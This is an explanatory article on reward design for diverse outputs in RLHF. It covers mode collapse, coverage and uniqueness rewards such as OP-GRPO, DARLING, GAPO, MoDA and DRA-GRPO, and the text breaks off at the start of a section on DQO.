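# Reward design for diverse responses: coverage, uniqueness and format in RLHF

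## Why would a model need to be rewarded for variety?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any response. The language model then learns to produce responses that score well. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude were trained this way. One side effect is mode collapse, in which the trained model concentrates on a few responses although others are equally good. For example, if asked twenty times for a joke about coffee, it may give much the same joke each time.

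One remedy is to change the score so that it rewards variety as well as quality. The need for this comes from how the ordinary score affects a model's output.

### From preferences to a training signal

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) describes the standard RLHF pipeline as three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate example answers. Reward modelling turns human comparisons into a scoring function. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to score higher on that function.

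The literature calls the model in training the policy and treats it as a probability distribution π over possible responses y to a prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference model, π_ref. Training looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence here means the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy drifts from the starting model. β sets the strength of the penalty, which is meant to preserve the starting model's useful behaviour.

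Several algorithms can pursue this objective. Much of the work on diversity rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, count among the usual choices for post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on raw text. For each prompt, GRPO draws a sample group of K responses from the policy, scores them, and converts each reward r_i into an advantage:

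A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the response and a negative one lowers it, while a clipping rule limits how much a single step can change. If four responses have rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation (dividing by four) is about 0.141, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Li and colleagues omit this division from their variant, arguing that it amplifies noise.

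This calculation does not include variety. The two responses that scored 0.7 would have zero advantage whether they were word-for-word copies or two unrelated ideas. If the response that scored 0.9 is the joke the model always tells, its probability still goes up.

### Why maximising reward narrows output

Without the KL penalty, the objective is expected reward, which is the average of the rewards of individual responses, weighted by the policy's probabilities. This average is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes the pressure towards collapse to the objective itself. On this account, the KL penalty only counteracts that pressure, and it needs careful tuning to do so.

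How hard it pushes back is something one can calculate, because the penalised objective has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the steps. Fix a prompt and differentiate the objective with respect to each probability π(y), adding a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one:

r(y) − β (log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

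Solving for log π(y) gives log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. Exponentiating and normalising then gives the optimal policy:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

So the best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. For two responses a and b, the odds of a against b are the reference odds multiplied by exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β). This factor grows exponentially with the reward gap relative to β, so even a small gap can change the odds a lot when β is small. The table shows the effect for two competing answers when one scores 0.1 more than the other.

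| β | Odds multiplier | Better answer's share, from 50% | Better answer's share, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.3% | 94% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.10 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |

The penalty for leaving the reference model is too small to prevent the first row. If the reference model gives each of two answers half the time, dropping one completely produces a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.69. At β = 0.02, this reduces the reward by 0.014, while dropping the worse answer raises the expected reward by 0.05. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes more generally that this direction of the KL divergence penalises the policy only where the policy places probability, so it tends to favour settling on one peak and ignoring others.

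The same calculation also applies to whole strategies for solving a problem. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a lower bound on the share of the highest-reward strategy when every other strategy's reward is lower by at least a given gap. With a gap of 0.1, β = 0.02 and a starting share of 10%, the best strategy's share is at least 94%, however many other strategies there are.

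One formal objection is that the KL penalty already prevents mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws this conclusion from a proof that the KL-regularised optimum gives every response a nonzero probability so long as the reference model does. The proof is sound if collapse means probabilities reaching zero, but a user will still rarely see an answer with a probability of 0.7%.

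When two responses score the same, however, the multiplier is one and the reference odds don't change, so a 90:10 split in the reference model is still 90:10 at the optimum. In theory, then, maximising a penalised reward does not collapse a true tie, but a quality score alone does not make the rarer answer more likely either. True ties are scarce in practice, because a reward model returns a continuous number and small differences between equally good jokes may be noise. At β = 0.02, noise of 0.1 is enough to produce the first row of the table.

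The differences may also lean in one direction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate text prefer the familiar, and that this typicality bias is a cause of mode collapse in its own right. They model the learned reward as the true usefulness of a response plus α times its log-probability under the reference model, plus noise. Substituting this into the optimal policy gives

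π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than one, which sharpens the reference distribution even among equally good responses. If α equalled β, for example, γ would be 2, and reference odds of 9 to 1 would become 81 to 1. The bias breaks ties in favour of the most conventional answer, but rarer answers disappear almost entirely only when γ is very large.

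To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Text more probable under a base model (one with no post-training) still tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM 4.5 Base. I would not attribute all of this effect to bias.

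ꯁ

Two equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, and clear text is often probable text. The 0.57 estimate also depends on using log-probability per token and on HelpSteer's rating scale, so one can't simply put it into the formula with the β from another training run.

### What the measurements show

The early controlled evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who trained LLaMA 7B, now an old model, to summarise Reddit posts with β at 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and compared the RLHF model with its SFT predecessor on three measures: distinct word sequences, embedding distance (one minus the cosine similarity of the vectors that represent two texts), and how often sentences from different outputs contradicted rather than implied one another. The RLHF model's summaries were much less varied on the first two measures and no different on the third, but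 the model performed better on unfamiliar inputs.

When Kirk and colleagues raised β, variety for a given input fell along with performance. The fall in performance was expected, but the formula above implies that a higher β should preserve variety by keeping the policy closer to the SFT model. The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, which actual training runs may not reach, so raising the KL penalty is not a reliable way to preserve variety.

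Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of Tulu-3 70B's responses to a poem-continuation task at successive training stages, using the average embedding distance between responses, expressed as a percentage. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each stage roughly halved the variety, but the larger loss in percentage points came during SFT, before any preference training. A reward for variety in the last stage therefore also has to make up for variety lost during SFT.

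Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on GRPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, rewarding only quality. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of response quality, rose from 31.9% to 48.7%, while its average number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a test of variety, fell from 5.28 to 2.08. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that average fell from 2.95 to 2.31.

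*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025), the best-known study of the problem, sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of more than 70 finished models. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same prompt had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

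Those figures need a point of comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reproduced an average similarity of about 0.8 with 15 newer models, then measured the similarity between responses that answer the same prompt with plainly different ideas. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Sharing a prompt therefore accounts for much of the similarity, but not all of it, since the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither study has a human baseline. Some concentration is clear even without embeddings. Of the 750 metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, 80.5% compared it to a river, although people have also made that comparison since Heraclitus.

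Not every kind of training narrows a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that model outputs can be more or less varied than a target set, depending on the model and the dataset. That finding concerns supervised fine-tuning, and the paper accepts that preference optimisation reduces variety.

Researchers also disagree about whether the remedy has to be a reward. Zhang and colleagues found that, after DPO, asking the Tulu model for several responses with their probabilities kept variety at around 30%, about two thirds of the base model's level. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded prompts and cut the share of the most common idea from 0.48 to about 0.35 among responses they could classify, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Prompting takes little effort and recovers some of the variety that training hid. Jiang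 and colleagues argue for acting in training because users should get variety without having to know the right prompt.

### Two kinds of variety

The prompting result depends on the distinction between variety within one response, as when a model is asked for five jokes, and variety across samples, as when it is asked for one joke five separate times. A model can do well at the first and badly at the second.

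A model asked whether it is wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings might give three views: that honesty is a duty, that kindness can outweigh it, and that the answer depends on what the friend would want to know. If it gives that same response every time, it has high within-response variety but no across-sample variety. Another model might defend honesty in one sample, defend kindness in the next and appeal to the friend's wishes in a third. Its across-sample variety is high, but each reader sees only one view and may never learn that the model could have offered another.

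Some prompts allow variety between samples but not within a single response. Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for a single shop in which to look for a leather wallet, so a list would have broken the instruction. All four samples were "Amazon". Other prompts don't call for either kind of variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives the example of Albert Einstein's birthday.

The distinction also matters for training. A program can score within-response variety from a single response, but a score for across-sample variety depends on the other samples in the group, and this dependence creates difficulties for GRPO.

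Work on contested questions makes a parallel distinction between Overton pluralism and distributional pluralism. Overton pluralism asks that one response present the range of reasonable viewpoints. It is named after the Overton window, the set of views that a society regards as acceptable at a given time. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, formalise the aim as a set of defensible perspectives within that window. Distributional pluralism asks that repeated samples match the spread of answers in a population. If 70% of people would tell the white lie and 30% would not, about seven samples in ten should favour telling it. An even split would have more variety but would not match the population, so maximising variety across samples does not necessarily achieve distributional pluralism.

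Rewards for these aims draw on four components. A coverage reward increases with the share of wanted answers or viewpoints that the output contains. A uniqueness reward increases with how much a viewpoint differs from the others in the same response, or how much a response differs from the others in its group. A format reward is given for following a prescribed structure, which lets a program find and score the separate viewpoints. A quality reward scores how good or correct a response is on its own. Fu and colleagues add the first three, measuring uniqueness within each response, while Li and colleagues multiply quality by a measure of how much each response differs from the rest of its group.

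## How can a reward measure coverage?

A coverage reward needs a list of what a complete response would contain and a way to recognise those items when the model paraphrases them. In Fu and colleagues' OP-GRPO (Overton Pluralistic GRPO), for example, each training prompt comes with a set of reference viewpoints, and a response that contains four out of eight scores 0.5 for coverage.

### Where the reference viewpoints come from

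The references come from ValuePrism, a dataset of everyday situations and the values, rights and duties that bear on each. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, had a language model write these items and asked people to check a sample. Fu and colleagues rewrote every item as a sentence of the form "In the perspective of [name], [explanation]" and grouped the sentences by situation. The result, OP-V1, has 31,028 situations. (They describe ValuePrism as holding 218,000 situations, but that number makes more sense as a count of viewpoints, about seven per situation.)

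Many of these sentences repeated each other. Because ValuePrism sorts viewpoints into values, rights and duties, one idea can turn up under several headings. The idea that theft violates the owner's property rights, for example, may appear once as a legal point and again as a moral one. Fu and colleagues therefore cleaned the data in three stages:

1. A small sentence-similarity model compared every pair of explanations within a situation and flagged pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.65.
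2. Qwen3-14B, a language model, judged three times whether each flagged pair had the same meaning. If it answered yes at least twice, the pipeline deleted one of the two.
3. Fu and colleagues discarded situations that now had only one or two viewpoints. Where three or four remained, Qwen3-14B wrote enough new ones to reach five, and people reviewed and lightly edited them.

The first two stages found repetition in 16,123 situations, just over half. Qwen3-14B agreed with the human label 90.5% of the time on 100 pairs that Fu and colleagues labelled by hand. The third stage removed 247 situations and added about 4,100 viewpoints to another 3,284. The final set, OP-V2, has 30,781 situations, and the share without any repetition rose from 48.0% to 90.8%. The 90.8% estimate comes from the same kind of similarity model and language-model judge that did the cleaning.

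### Recognising the same viewpoint in different words

OP-GRPO compares a response with the references by using a Sentence Transformer, a small model that turns whole sentences into vectors, and taking the cosine similarity of those vectors. Off-the-shelf versions tend to score sentences as similar when they share a topic and wording. This is a problem because all viewpoints on a prompt share its topic. For example, "Lying is wrong because honesty is a duty" and "Lying is wrong because it damages trust" are worded similarly but give different reasons.

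Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 15,328 triplets to make it more sensitive to that difference. Each triplet has an anchor sentence a, a positive p that expresses the same viewpoint, and a negative n that expresses a different one. They ranked the other viewpoints on the same prompt from most to least similar to the anchor, and a language model checked them in that order. The first sentence it judged redundant became the positive, and the first it judged distinct became the negative. The negatives therefore tend to look like the anchor but mean something else, and these are the cases the model most needs to learn.

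For each triplet, training reduces

m + sim(a, n) − sim(a, p)

This raises the anchor's similarity to the positive and lowers its similarity to the negative. The constant m is the margin by which the positive should be closer to the anchor than the negative is. A margin loss normally stops at zero once the gap reaches m. The published formula has no such floor, and without one m has no effect on training, so it's worth checking the code before reproducing the method.

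### Matching viewpoints to references

During training, a program extracts the viewpoints from a response and compares each with every reference. This gives a similarity matrix with one row per candidate viewpoint and one column per reference. The simplest matching rule assigns each candidate to its most similar reference if their similarity exceeds a threshold.

The problem is that several candidates can match the same reference. Fu and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition left in the data and partly to wording, because references reuse terms from the prompt, share stock moral and legal phrases, and often start the same way before their arguments diverge. A reference full of common phrases can then be the nearest match for several different ideas.

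Take the earlier question of whether it is wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings. Suppose there are four references and a response offers three viewpoints, with these invented similarities:

| Candidate | Honesty is a duty | Kindness can outweigh honesty | It depends on what the friend wants | Lies damage trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: People owe each other the truth | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
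| B: Honesty keeps trust alive between friends | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| C: Sparing pain can matter more than candour | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

In the example shown, B's similarity to the duty reference is 0.79 because both mention honesty. The simple rule matches both A and B to "Honesty is a duty" and C to "Kindness can outweigh honesty". Only two of the four references count as covered, so the score is 0.5, even though the response also includes the point about trust.

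Fu and colleagues replace this with mutual-best greedy matching. The program first masks frequent words from the prompt, so that they affect the similarities less. It then ignores every entry below 0.70, pairs the candidate and reference with the highest remaining similarity, removes that row and column, and repeats until no entry is left. In the example:

1. The highest entry is 0.91, so A takes "Honesty is a duty".
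2. The highest entry left is 0.83, so C takes "Kindness can outweigh honesty".
3. B's remaining similarities are 0.50 and 0.76, so it takes "Lies damage trust".

Three of the four references now count, and the coverage score is 0.75. Nothing matches the reference about the friend's wishes.

The paper's equation defines a valid pair as one in which each member is the other's best match in the matrix. Applied once, this definition would leave B out, because its best match is the reference already taken by A, and the score would stay at 0.5. The pseudocode avoids this by repeating the search after each removal, which makes it ordinary greedy matching with a threshold. It also tests whether each chosen pair is a mutual best match, but the test never changes the result, because the largest entry left in a matrix is always the largest in its own row and column.

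Greedy matching can also credit a repeated idea twice. Suppose the response had given viewpoint A twice and left out B. One copy would match the duty reference, and the other would match "Lies damage trust" at 0.74, which is above the threshold. Coverage would still be 0.75, even though the response contained only two distinct ideas. This can happen because the one-to-one rule stops two candidates from sharing a reference, so the repeated idea may be matched to a different one.

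The greedy rule can also undercount coverage. If one candidate has similarities of 0.80 and 0.78 to two references and another has 0.75 and 0.50, the rule accepts the 0.80 pair and leaves the second candidate with only the 0.50 match. Swapping the pairs would cover both references. An algorithm that looks for the best overall assignment would make that swap, but Fu and colleagues' ablation compares the greedy rule only with naive matching.

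### How well the matching works

Before training, Fu and colleagues tested whether the matcher could find the right references. They took references from OP-V2, paraphrased some by hand, and recorded which reference each paraphrase came from. The first part of the test used one to five paraphrases and at least five references, and the second used three references and three to five candidates. A method got credit for an item only if it got every match right.

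The fine-tuned similarity model with greedy matching reached an accuracy of 0.944, compared with 0.816 for the best language-model judge tested, Qwen3-8B without its reasoning mode. Most of that gap came from the second part, where the similarity model scored 0.867 and the judge scored 0.600. In the first part, they scored 0.990 and 0.945. The similarity model was also about 16 times faster, at 0.122 seconds per prompt, which matters for a reward that has to score several responses to thousands of prompts.

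This isn't strong evidence against language-model judges in general. The four that Fu and colleagues tried had 3 to 8 billion parameters and were told to include viewpoints that a response merely implied, while the test required an exact set of matches. One result looks like a formatting problem. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.825 with three paraphrases and at least five references, but only 0.175 with three candidates and three references, which should be no harder.

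The 0.944 is also slightly inflated, because it is the best result from a tuning grid of 112 combinations of threshold and training scale, and there is no separate test set for the winning combination. Neighbouring thresholds did almost as well, with 0.938 at 0.69 and 0.934 at 0.71, so the result does not seem to depend on a threshold of exactly 0.70.

A larger concern is that paraphrases are easier to match than the text a model produces in training. A careful paraphrase keeps one viewpoint intact and has one correct match. A model in training may merge two viewpoints, state half of one, or add something that no reference contains. It may also write "Honesty matters, but kindness comes first", which mentions one view to defend another. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark of argumentative text, found that current language models misread such concessions and overestimate the number of viewpoints.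 It tested language models, not sentence-similarity models, but the difficulty is in the text itself.

A more direct test of the reward is to train a model with it. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with four versions of the reward, with the fine-tuning and the matching rule each switched on or off. They scored the trained models' responses with a separate natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates the probability that one text implies another. The table gives the average probability, as a percentage, that a response implied the reference viewpoints.

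| Similarity model | Matching | Prompts with 5 viewpoints | Prompts with 10 viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Greedy one-to-one | 54.6 | 42.3 |
| Fine-tuned | Naive | 39.4 | 29.8 |
| Off-the-shelf | Greedy one-to-one | 42.0 | 36.0 |
| Off-the-shelf | Naive | 30.1 | 25.2 |

Both parts matter, but the matching rule matters more. With neither part, training does about as well as asking the original model for several perspectives, which scored 33.2 and 24.6. A policy apparently learns little about coverage when its coverage score contains many wrong matches.

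However, the two tests give different estimates of how much fine-tuning helps. With greedy matching, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the paraphrases only from 0.909 to 0.944, but it added 12.6 points after training on five-viewpoint prompts. The paraphrase test may be too easy to reveal the off-the-shelf model's mistakes. Some of the difference could also be chance, since each row of the table describes a single trained model. The NLI score also uses references from the same dataset, so the ablation can test whether a better matcher brings responses closer to that reference list, but not whether the list is good.

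### Other targets for coverage

When a prompt has a known list of valid answers, a program can check a response against the list without a similarity model. For the planets of the solar system, it can look for eight names and mark Pluto as wrong. For opinions, the closest equivalent is a yes-or-no question. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) used a judge model to label each response as yes, no, both or other, so a response that gives both sides covers the whole list. This is easy to score, but few disputes have only two positions. Answers to "Should a city ban cars from its centre?" can also concern exemptions, timing and who pays.

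Another approach is to find the viewpoints by asking people. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, did this for OvertonBench, a set of 60 questions about politics and values. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person took three questions, and for each one they:

- wrote a short answer of their own
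- rated how well responses from eight language models represented their perspective, from 1 to 5
- voted to agree, disagree or stay neutral on at least ten answers from other participants.

A clustering algorithm then grouped people who voted alike, and each group stands for one viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4. Coverage is again the share of viewpoints covered, but the participants' votes determine which opinions belong together, rather than a sentence-similarity threshold.

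A coverage reward must also set how much each viewpoint counts. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on gun control. If all six count equally, a response that represents only the demand for stricter laws, held by about 61% of participants, and a mixed position held by about 5% scores 2/6, or 0.33. If each viewpoint counts in proportion to the number of people who hold it, the same response scores about 0.66. Both versions are defensible, but proportional weighting gives little reward for covering any view outside the majority, while equal weighting rewards rare and common views the same.

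The choice between weighted and unweighted scores matters in practice because the groups can be very small. Each question had about 60 participants, and on defunding the police the algorithm divided them into 17 groups, with fewer than four people per group on average. On diversity programmes in the workplace, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of four groups, for an unweighted score of 0.25, but its weighted score was 0.017, which corresponds to about one person in 60. An unweighted reward would have given the model a quarter of the full score for covering that one participant's opinion.

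People can't rate every response in a training run, so a reward based on OvertonBench would need a model to predict their ratings. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for this on the 15 most political questions and reported a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. That figure averages eight comparisons, each of which replaced the human ratings for only one of the eight language models. Comparing all eight predicted scores with all eight human scores in their results gives a rank correlation of about 0.26. Much of the drop comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh in the human ratings and first in Gemini's predictions. The typical error in a score was small, and the models' true scores were close together, so the predictor may still be useful for rough screening, but I'd be much more cautious about training on it.

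People can also disagree about what counts as being represented. In OvertonBench, people rate how far the response as a whole represents their perspective, and someone whose view gets one sentence out of ten may give a low rating. When Fu and colleagues used the benchmark, they told their judge model to look for at least one clear viewpoint that matched the person's own. That definition suits a response meant for many readers, but it is easier to satisfy, and its scores are not comparable with the original ones.

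Researchers can also take opinions from existing discussions. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada and colleagues (2026) present PLURALEVAL, which breaks crowd responses into small claims that don't overlap and checks how many of them a model's output covers. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares outputs with individual human responses, without using categories. This can pick up details such as events and relationships in a story, which a list of opinions would leave out.

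For fiction, the target can be a set of attributes, such as the nine genres, three styles and three tones used in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026). A single story can't reasonably cover nine genres, so the paper measures coverage across the sample group. A judge model labels every story, and each story gets a higher reward when the number of stories in its category is close to an even share. The judge agreed with human labels 89.86% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with one another (91.63%).

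Suppose a group has eight stories and the three tones are humorous, sombre and neutral. The most even split is 3, 3 and 2. If six stories are humorous and two are sombre, the humorous count is three away from the nearest count in that split, and the largest possible distance is five. Each humorous story therefore scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, while each sombre story scores 1. Training then favours the sombre tone, the less common of the two that appeared, although nothing directly penalises the missing neutral tone.

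Labels like these are easier to assign than viewpoints, and every story gets its own score. But an even split is an arbitrary target. A prompt for a funeral scene doesn't obviously need as many humorous versions as sombre ones. The score also misses variety in anything the list leaves out, such as plot.

### What the coverage score leaves out

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, separate two quantities that are easy to run together:

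coverage = matched viewpoints / reference viewpoints

validity = matched viewpoints / viewpoints in the response

Coverage is equivalent to recall, and validity to precision. OP-GRPO's coverage score measures only recall. Suppose a prompt has ten reference viewpoints. One response gives eight viewpoints and matches six references, while another gives 20 and matches seven. The second scores higher on coverage, 0.7 to 0.6, even though its validity is only 0.35, compared with 0.75 for the first. Its 13 unmatched viewpoints could be false, irrelevant or offensive without changing its coverage score.

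Adding a viewpoint can never lower the coverage reward. The new viewpoint may replace an existing one as the match for a reference, but that reference stays covered, and the displaced viewpoint may match another. The reward therefore encourages the model to keep adding viewpoints, and Fu and colleagues saw responses grow longer when they trained without a uniqueness reward.

A precision penalty, which deducts something for each unmatched viewpoint, would work well when the reference list is complete, as with the planets. With opinions, it could discourage the model from expressing viewpoints that the list missed. The recall-only score does not penalize those viewpoints. Judging separately whether each unmatched viewpoint is defensible would be better than either approach, but that judgement would need its own validation. Wu and Bodhwani warn that automated judges need checking against people,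 especially on perspectives unfamiliar to the judge.

So a great deal depends on how complete the reference set is. The human checks on ValuePrism mainly show that its items are reasonable. In a 10% sample, all three annotators marked 91% of the values, rights and duties as good. Sorensen and colleagues also asked the annotators to add anything missing, which they did only 0.35% of the time. This is weak evidence of completeness, because approving a list is much easier than thinking of what it lacks, and Sorensen and colleagues note that the annotators did not seem to find the latter easy. In a further study, 613 people from varied backgrounds marked whether they agreed with the items and whether any perspective was missing. This is a better check, but it covered only 100 situations.

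Fu and colleagues call their references "human reference perspectives", while Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe ValuePrism as "ungrounded in real human data". The latter seems a fairer description of the viewpoints' origin, although people did review some of them. For OP-V2, Qwen3-14B also classified viewpoints as duplicates and wrote the extra ones. The same model wrote the 16,000 example responses that Fu and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning before they applied the reward. Views that these models tend to omit can therefore be missing from both the examples and the reward. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may lean towards the values of majority groups. They also can't weight viewpoints by how many people hold them, because the list was written by a language model and not collected from a population.

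The trained models also pick up patterns from the list. Fu and colleagues print one response about stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed. Seven of the response's 13 perspectives have names beginning with "Right to" or "Duty", which are categories in ValuePrism. "Rule of law" and "Duty to uphold the law" are separate entries, with the same point under each, that theft is wrong because it breaks the law.

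## How can a reward measure uniqueness?

A coverage reward never falls when a response repeats itself, so repetition needs a separate score. A uniqueness reward can measure repetition among the viewpoints within one response or among the responses in a sample group.

### Repetition inside one response

In OP-GRPO, a program compares every pair of viewpoints that a response lists, using the cosine similarity of their vectors. It works through the pairs from most to least similar and merges two viewpoints into one cluster whenever their similarity reaches a duplicate threshold. The score is then

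uniqueness = distinct clusters / listed viewpoints

A response that lists eight viewpoints that fall into six clusters scores 0.75. Deleting the two repeats would raise the score to 1, so this reward penalizes the padding that a coverage reward encourages.

A response with a single viewpoint scores 1, and so does a response with ten different ones. The ratio doesn't reward the number of viewpoints, so a model trained on it alone could learn to give one short opinion. OP-GRPO relies on its coverage reward, which has a much larger weight, to prevent this.

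Fu and colleagues call the score "group perspective uniqueness", where "group" means the list of viewpoints in one response, not GRPO's sample group. If all the responses in a sample group were identical, each could still score 1, so the reward encourages variety only within a response, not across samples.

The merging rule can also join viewpoints that differ. For example, a response might give three reasons not to tell a white lie: people owe each other the truth, honesty keeps trust alive between friends, and lies damage trust. If the second is similar enough to both of the others, all three end up in one cluster and the score is 1/3, even when the similarity between the first and third is well below the threshold. A longer list gives more chances for this to happen.

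For training, Fu and colleagues convert the ratio into a stepped reward. A ratio of exactly 1 receives 0.3, a ratio above 0.8 but below 1 receives 0.2, a ratio above 0.6 and up to 0.8 receives 0.1, and anything lower receives nothing. They argue that steps make training less sensitive to small fluctuations in similarity. The steps also make the effect of a repeat depend on the length of the list. One repeat lowers the reward by 0.3 in a list of two viewpoints, by 0.2 in a list of five and by 0.1 in a list of six. In a list of 20, one repeat and three repeats both lower it by 0.1.

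### Comparing separate responses

Suppose a prompt asks for one city to visit, and the four sampled responses are Paris, Paris, Paris and Lagos. Each response contains one viewpoint, so OP-GRPO's ratio would be 1 for all four. A measure of variety across samples should score Lagos higher than Paris. To compare the options, we can use invented cosine similarities of 1 between identical answers and 0.1 between Paris and Lagos.

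The simplest approach is to average how much a response differs from the others. Li and colleagues do this in DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning):

uniqueness of y_i = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ d(y_i, y_j), summed over the other responses

Here d is 1 if a trained classifier labels two responses as different in meaning and 0 if it labels them as the same. Each Paris response differs from one of the three others, so it scores 1/3. The Lagos response differs from all three, so it scores 1.

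As written, the paper's formula would reward repetition, because it sets d equal to the output of a classifier that returns 1 for equivalent responses. The paper's worked example shows that the opposite is intended, so an implementation needs to set d to 1 when responses differ. In that example, two of four programming jokes play on the double meaning of "bug" and score 2/3 each, while the other two score 1.

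A program can also count how often each answer occurs. Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, developed such a reward, called GAPO (Group-Aware Policy Optimization), for prompts that list the allowed answers. They had asked GPT-4o to pick from a list of eight countries, and it chose Japan 75% of the time. When they shuffled the list, it still chose Japan 73% of the time, so position explained little of the preference. GAPO gives a valid answer

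1 − (f − 1/L)

where f is the answer's share of the valid responses in the group and L is the number of allowed answers. An invalid answer gets −1. If the prompt had listed Paris, Lagos, Dakar and Lima, each Paris response would score 1 − (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.5 and Lagos would score 1.

GAPO's 1/L term adds the same amount to every valid answer's score, so it changes only how far invalid answers fall below valid ones, even though it makes an even split look like the target. If an answer occurs c times in a group of K valid responses, DARLING's score is (K − c) / (K − 1) and GAPO's is 1 + 1/L − c/K. Both decrease linearly with c, so they rank the responses identically, and standard GRPO would convert them into the same advantages. In practice, GAPO needs answers that a program can match exactly, while DARLING's classifier can compare free text.

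MoDA (MOde-conditioned Diversity Alignment), the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, looks only at the closest of the other responses:

uniqueness of y_i = the smallest value of (1 − similarity(y_i, y_j)) / 2 among the other responses

A reward can measure a response's uniqueness as half the embedding distance to its nearest neighbour. MoDA samples six responses per prompt, each with a different role number in its instructions, then removes any hidden reasoning and compares the final answers. In the city example, each Paris response scores 0 because it has an exact copy, while Lagos scores 0.45.

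MoDA compares each response with its nearest neighbour because an average can be high when several responses are copies and one is an outlier. DARLING gives each Paris response a third of the full score only because Lagos is also in the group, while MoDA gives those copies 0. The drawback is that the number of copies no longer affects the score, so an answer scores 0 whether it occurs twice among six responses or all six times.

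Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, divide a response's reward by its total similarity to the group:

adjusted reward = reward / (1 + summed similarity to the other responses)

The sum comes from graph-cut functions, which measure how strongly one part of a network connects to the rest. With a quality reward of 1, each Paris response gets 1 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.1) = 0.32 and the Lagos response gets 1 / (1 + 0.3) = 0.77.

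The idea resembles survey weighting, where each member of an over-sampled group counts for less. If different cities had a similarity of 0, each of the three Paris responses would get a third of the reward, and together they would get as much as the Lagos response. When rewards are negative, division moves a redundant response's reward closer to zero, so a common bad answer would be penalized less than a rare one.

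### Measuring the whole set

Another approach is to score the group of responses as a whole, then work out what each one adds. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a determinant for this in its method, DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization).

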